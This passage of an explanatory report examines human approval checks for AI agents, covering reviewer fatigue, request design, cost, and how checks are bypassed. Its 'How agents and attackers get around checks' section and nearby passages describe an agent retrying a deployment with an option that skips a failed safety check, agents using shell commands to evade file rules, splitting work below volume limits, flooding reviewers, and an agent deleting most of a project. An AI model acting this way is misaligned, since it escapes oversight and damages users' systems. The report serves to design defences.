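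The decline with repetition very probably applies to agents' requests, since Anthropic's testers also refused less often as they saw more prompts. The spread of habituation to similar contexts may matter even more for step-up checks. If a request to export 4,000 records looks like the routine prompts a manager has approved all morning, the manager may approve it out of habit. The dangerous command in Anthropic's test appeared in a prompt that looked like the routine ones. A step-up request should therefore look different from a routine one, and perhaps arrive somewhere else, such as on the manager's phone.

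Changing how a request looks every time seems less promising for agents. It might get a manager to look at a command, but the manager would still have to understand it. The recovery after a break suggests that people would judge five requests spread over a day better than five in a row, which is plausible but untested for agents.

The click-through rates themselves don't apply to agents' requests. A browser shows a security warning when it detects a possible problem, whereas an ordinary permission prompt can appear when nothing is wrong. A step-up request is closer to a browser warning because a sharp change in behaviour triggers it, though most will still be false alarms.

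### Does it help to ask less often?

No published experiment seems to have compared prompting users only at transitions with prompting them for every action. The closest is probably *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for one scripted day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

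Showing people fewer and more relevant requests did not make them block more of the unwanted actions. One group had to approve or refuse all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. Another group decided on only ten, including all seven unwanted ones, because an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions. This group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions.

With 34 people in one group and 44 in the other, that difference could easily be chance. People also spent only about two minutes making decisions in the whole session, so they had little time to develop the fatigue that fewer prompts should prevent. And the model selected actions that didn't clearly fit the task, which is different from detecting a change in the assistant's behaviour.

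A third group in Yan's study set a rule beforehand for each of four kinds of action: the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unwanted actions that came up as requests. Some people had said before the simulated day began that the assistant should never take certain actions on its own initiative. When 56 of those actions later came up as requests, people approved 24.

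An interruption at the right moment can help people notice problems. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked on everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had manipulated. People noticed something questionable 8.6% of the time with only a general notice at the start, and 25.0% of the time with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious.

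The alert helped most when people could check the output easily. In a web-search task, the share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in an email task it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The exact gains are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting group sizes. Every task contained an attack, so the study couldn't measure how people would respond after repeated false alarms.

A long run of good work may make people less alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden mistake. They caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly since the failure.

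The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But an accounts-payable agent might process invoices correctly for weeks before it makes a dangerous request, and by then the finance manager may no longer expect a problem. Asking the manager how sure they are wouldn't help much, because in the same study, people who had missed a hidden mistake rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

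Researchers could test step-up checks directly by giving one group a prompt for every action and another group prompts only at transitions, then planting one harmful action late in a long session. If 17% of the first group and 34% of the second refused that action, about 100 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study would also need to measure how much harmless work each group refused.

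### More information in the request

There is better evidence that the content of a request matters. Hossain and colleagues, whose monitor tracks where an agent's files came from, also tested how to present that information to people. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, giving 960 decisions in total.

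The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and described their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

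| What people saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Linked account of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Almost three-quarters of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as task length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the linked account reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The linked account seemed to save people about five seconds per decision.

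People also refused more legitimate requests as the interfaces became more detailed, so whether the extra detail is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose that 4% of 1,000 requests are harmful, as with the trigger in the earlier example. Replacing the short description with the linked account would prevent about 12 harmful approvals, but it would also cause 56 more wrong refusals and add nearly five hours of decision time. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the added refusals and time would be about the same, but the change would prevent only about one harmful approval per 3,000 requests. Detailed requests are therefore much easier to justify after a trigger than for routine actions.

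These calculations assume that people would behave as they did in the experiment, where half of the requests were harmful. When harmful requests are rare, people may become less suspicious and approve more requests, both harmful and harmless. The analysis was also exploratory, with no plan registered in advance.

### What a step-up request should show

For the export of 4,000 supplier records, a useful request might contain the following:

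| Part of the request | Example | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The agent usually exports about 20 records an hour, and this file has 4,000 | Inferred, not tested |
| The exact action | Send this file, with these columns, to this server | Tested: fewer harmful approvals than with a short description |
| Its reach | 4,000 suppliers' bank account numbers would leave the company, and nobody could recall them | Mostly inferred from problems with existing prompts |
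| The user's instruction | "Send the auditor summary totals only" | Tested only in combination with a log |
| Evidence to check | Links to the steps that produced the file | Tested as part of the linked account, with an uncertain gain over the log |

The first row applies only to step-up checks. A manager who sees only "export 4,000 records" may not know that this is 200 times the usual hourly total. The request should include that comparison without calling the export suspicious. If most alarms are false, people will probably learn to ignore the word "suspicious", whereas the numbers differ each time and help the manager decide.

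Many current approval prompts don't show what an action will affect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of problems with agents and files, found that uninformative prompts contributed to the problems in 31 of them. These prompts showed a command but not its effects on files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should also show whether the action is reversible.

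The request should show the user's instruction in the user's own words, and its description of the action should come from the monitoring system's log, not from the agent. A manager who sees "summary totals only" beside a list of bank account numbers can spot the conflict immediately.

The request should make the evidence available without filling the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports three user studies, found that people miss errors when an interface lists and summarises an agent's steps. They need detail to find mistakes, but a full list is too long to read. For the export, the request could show the two or three steps that produced the file and link to the rest.

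Even a good summary does not always help people catch harmful requests. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the linked account, the same number as with the plain log. A wrong summary could do more damage than a log because it gives people a reason to stop looking. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing this by showing reviewers deliberately wrong summaries and measuring how often they notice the errors.

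## What checks cost and how they are bypassed

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the requests that best protected people from approving harmful actions took about twice as long to judge as the shortest ones. A check can also break someone's concentration, leave an agent idle overnight or stop work that should have gone ahead. When a check causes too much delay or disruption, people turn it off.

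### Time and attention

A single prompt usually takes only a few seconds to answer. In Yan's simulated day, people who decided on all 18 of the assistant's actions spent an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per action. When an AI model allowed eight of the actions, people spent an average of 120 seconds on the remaining ten. The number of prompts fell by 44% but the time fell by only 16%, probably because the model had removed the easiest requests.

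Those seconds don't include the time lost when a check interrupts other work, because supervising the assistant was the participants' only task. That loss may well be larger. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which cancels out the time an agent saves. Another found it exhausting to read and decide on each request.

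Fewer prompts would remove only part of the effort of supervising agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload but also that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very or extremely demanding. The most demanding task was understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written.

*More Than Just Good Passwords?* (2020), a study of login checks, found that logins with an extra proof of identity took a median of 42 seconds, compared with roughly ten seconds without one. People still preferred risk-based login to a system that always asked for a second proof, mainly because risk-based login asked less often.

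Some people can't complete the extra step. Google (2019) studied account security with researchers from two American universities. According to the security company Bitdefender, 38% of users in those experiments didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for extra proof, and 34% couldn't recall their secondary email address. The extra step stopped 52% of legitimate users from signing in at first, though 97% eventually got in. A finance manager who approves urgent payments by phone should therefore have a second way to approve them.

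### Stalled tasks and refused work

An approval prompt that nobody answers can delay an agent for hours. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and proposed three code changes. If it had needed approval at 10:05 p.m., it might have done nothing until the next morning.

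For overnight work, the important number is therefore the chance that the agent stops at least once. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex would have stopped to wait for a person on 7.2% of its actions under manual approval, compared with 0.03% under automated review. If stops were independent, a 300-action task would almost certainly stop at least once under manual approval, but would have only about a 9% chance of doing so under automated review.

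Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Auto mode may not be the cause, because users chose it themselves, and those with the most work to hand to an agent had the most reason to do so. The count also doesn't show how useful the changes were. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on some plans but left it optional on others, which made a better comparison possible. If output rose more on the plans where it became the default, self-selection would be a less likely explanation.

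Refused work is harder to measure, because someone has to decide whether each refusal was right. At the software company Gusto, auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of one team's Claude Code sessions since mid-May. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful without slowing legitimate work, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal. A Gusto engineer said the refusals made sense, but someone would have to review a sample to find out how many did.

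A coding agent can usually recover from a wrong refusal with one retry, but in medicine a wrong refusal can do much more harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes an alert that was almost impossible to override and caused clinically important delays to treatment. It also cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

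People override alerts much less often when doing so takes more effort. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a system that made doctors phone the laboratory to override alerts about repeating certain tests. They overrode only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years. That saving leaves out the doctors' time on the phone. The low override rate also doesn't prove that the other 97% of alerts were right, since some doctors may have given up on a useful test to avoid the call.

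### How users get around checks

Users respond to frequent approval prompts in three main ways, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Some give Codex full access, which removes the sandbox and the prompts. Some write rules that let a wide range of commands run without approval. Others keep the prompts but approve actions without fully understanding them.

The first two had become common in Claude Code by June 2026, according to figures published by Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt.

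Most of these rules hardly restricted the agent. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Such a program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can. If these are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, then about 97% of users with a rule had one that allowed almost anything. The share of users with rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

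Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure is less worrying, since it includes people who waived the prompt for one harmless command. Some sessions with checks bypassed may also have run in isolated environments where the agent could do little damage.

OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom let Codex run every command that began with "python". Trębacz and colleagues also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another Codex session with the checks switched off. A broad rule can mislead users more than full access does, because they still see occasional prompts and may assume that these cover the important actions.

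Both companies offer automated review as the alternative to manual approval, so they have an interest in showing that manual approval drives people to unsafe settings. But the pattern predates their products. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020) notes that users tend to disable extra login checks that appear too often.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reported problems. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Delete protection that switched back on automatically after the clean-up might have prevented this. The reports are public complaints, so they don't show how often disabled checks lead to harm.

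People who relax one check don't seem to make up for it with another. Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review more often, and were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% of all the developers logged or audited what their agents did. A company that doesn't keep such logs itself may have no record of what happened while the checks were off.

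### How agents and attackers get around checks

Work can stay below a volume limit because someone has deliberately split it up or because several sessions share a large job. The defence is to keep one total across sessions and agents, for example with a counter attached to the supplier table. The total has to persist after a session ends, or restarting the agent would reset it.

An agent can also get around a check by using a different tool. In 77 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the shell commands that could reach the same files. An agent can bypass a check even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes an agent whose deployment command failed a safety check and who then retried with an option that skipped the check.

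The remedy is to enforce the rule at the resource. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that applies access rules to the file itself, whichever program tries to open it. YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a sensitive file, because nobody can undo a leak. It holds the agent's changes and deletions in a temporary copy until the user accepts them at the end.

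In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary copy for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The final review still depends on the user's attention, and the method covers only files. The accounts-payable agent would need separate rules for the database and the payment system.

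A third way to bypass the checks is to exhaust the reviewer with harmless requests, which a badly configured agent could also do by accident. The best protection is to have fewer routine requests, so that a sudden flood is easy to notice. A company can also cap how many requests one agent may have waiting. An agent that reaches the cap would have to pause, and someone would investigate before answering any more of its requests.

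### The dispute over human approval

Some security specialists want people to keep approving consequential actions. *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, describes an emerging model in which an agent must get a person's cryptographic signature before it makes a financial transfer, deploys code or accesses sensitive data. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, also calls for verifiable human authorisation. IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) reports advice from a security conference to automate reversible, high-volume work and keep human approval for high-risk actions.

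Others think people should approve far less. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who said human involvement in many defence processes is "just too slow" when AI agents attack. A breach can now take as little as thirty seconds. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) adds that companies will soon have thousands of agents.

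The need for speed is a convincing argument against a check when delay causes damage, as when a company needs to isolate a hacked computer. It is much weaker for an export of supplier records, which can usually wait an hour.

A better reason to replace human approval is that people often judge requests badly. Anthropic's testers let through most of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked. In Yan's study, people approved 46% of the unwanted actions that the AI model referred to them. Refusing everything the model referred would have stopped all seven of those unwanted actions, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 actions that the user's task required.

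However, automated reviewers can also fail badly, as auto mode did when Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code vague instructions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Some users of auto mode still check certain actions themselves. An engineer at Gusto turns it off when working on live systems in order to check every tool call, and a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health doesn't let it approve messages to other people. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. These examples and the survey show which actions people want to control, but not how well they would judge the requests.

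For consequential actions, the value of a human check depends largely on how many harmful requests the person would catch after an automated reviewer has missed them. In the earlier example, the export of 4,000 records has a 1% chance of being a theft, which would cause a loss of €50,000. If an automated reviewer stops 89% of thefts, matching auto mode's rate in Anthropic's experiment, about 0.11% of the exports it approves are still thefts. A manager who catches half of those saves about €28 per check on average, well above the check's €5 cost. If the manager catches only 5%, roughly the share that Anthropic's testers caught among commands auto mode had missed, the saving is less than €3.

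No published study seems to have measured that share for rare, well-explained requests. Until one does, it is reasonable to keep human approval where a loss would be very large and irreversible, and let automated reviewers handle most of the rest. Approval also matters more if a company can't stop an agent quickly. In a preview of an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

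### Testing and tuning a system

A company can run a silent trial to learn how often a trigger will fire before it interrupts anyone. The system records each check it would have required but lets the action proceed, subject to any existing checks. Wiefling and colleagues did something similar with past logins. For each legitimate login, they restored the data as it stood at that moment, calculated the risk score and stored the decision. Restoring the earlier data matters because an unusual export may no longer stand out if the baseline already includes it.

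A silent trial can't show how a manager would answer or what the agent would do after a refusal. The company therefore has to keep measuring once the checks are live.

| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per task | The number rises | It also falls when people turn checks off |
| Share of alarms that are real | The share falls | A careless reviewer may record real alarms as false |
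| Overrides | People reverse many refusals | If overriding takes too much effort, people may abandon good work |
| Time to decision | Requests wait for hours, or people answer within seconds | An average can hide both problems |
| Disabled checks | More sessions run without checks, or more users write broad rules | Some of these sessions may be in isolated test environments |

OpenAI monitors measures for Codex such as the approval rate, added delay, user overrides and the commands that most often need review. It also tracks how often comments from its code-reviewing model lead to a change in the code, which is 52.7% of the time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they accepted some missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people will bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome".

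The equivalent for a step-up system is the share of checks after which someone refuses or changes the action. 52.7% would be the wrong target for that share, because harmful actions are rare, unlike faults in code.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so a system shouldn't relax its rules just because a manager keeps approving requests.

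A company can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting test requests that look harmful but do nothing if approved. Staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. The tests take some of the reviewers' attention, so they have to be infrequent, and with so few tests the results will be imprecise. If a manager refuses 12 of 20 test requests, their true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

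### One adjustment for the accounts-payable agent

Suppose a finance manager supervises three accounts-payable agents and can properly review ten requests a day. Each agent already triggers about three first-access checks a day. The company wants to add the hourly export limit of 33.4 records. If records were exported independently of one another, the limit would cause about two false alarms per agent in four weeks.

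A four-week silent trial produces 46 alarms per agent, all false. The log shows that the agents export records in batches of four, so the hourly totals vary more than the company assumed. With the new trigger live, the manager would have received about 14 requests a day instead of nine. The agents also work around the clock, so about two-thirds of the export checks would have come outside an eight-hour working day, and many exports would have waited until morning.

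Raising the limit to 46.8 records for all exports would cut the alarms to about four per agent, but it would also let an agent send 44 records an hour to an outside server without a check. In the log, 45 of the 46 alarms involved files going to the company's own archive, so the company raises the limit only for the archive. The company can now expect about five alarms per agent in four weeks, and the manager's total stays just under ten requests a day.

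The change makes the system slower to notice unusual exports to the archive. If these double to 40 records an hour, they no longer trigger the hourly limit. They trigger the daily limit of 611 records in the sixteenth hour, when about 640 records have moved within the company. That is acceptable if few people can open the archive. But an agent could copy records there and then send them elsewhere, so the stricter limit also has to count records that leave the archive.

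Once the trigger is live, the company tests the manager by planting a request to send 40 supplier records to an unknown server. One result is weak evidence, but if the manager approves several such requests within seconds, cutting the number of alarms was not enough. The company should then move some of the nine daily first-access checks to an automated reviewer before it adds another trigger.
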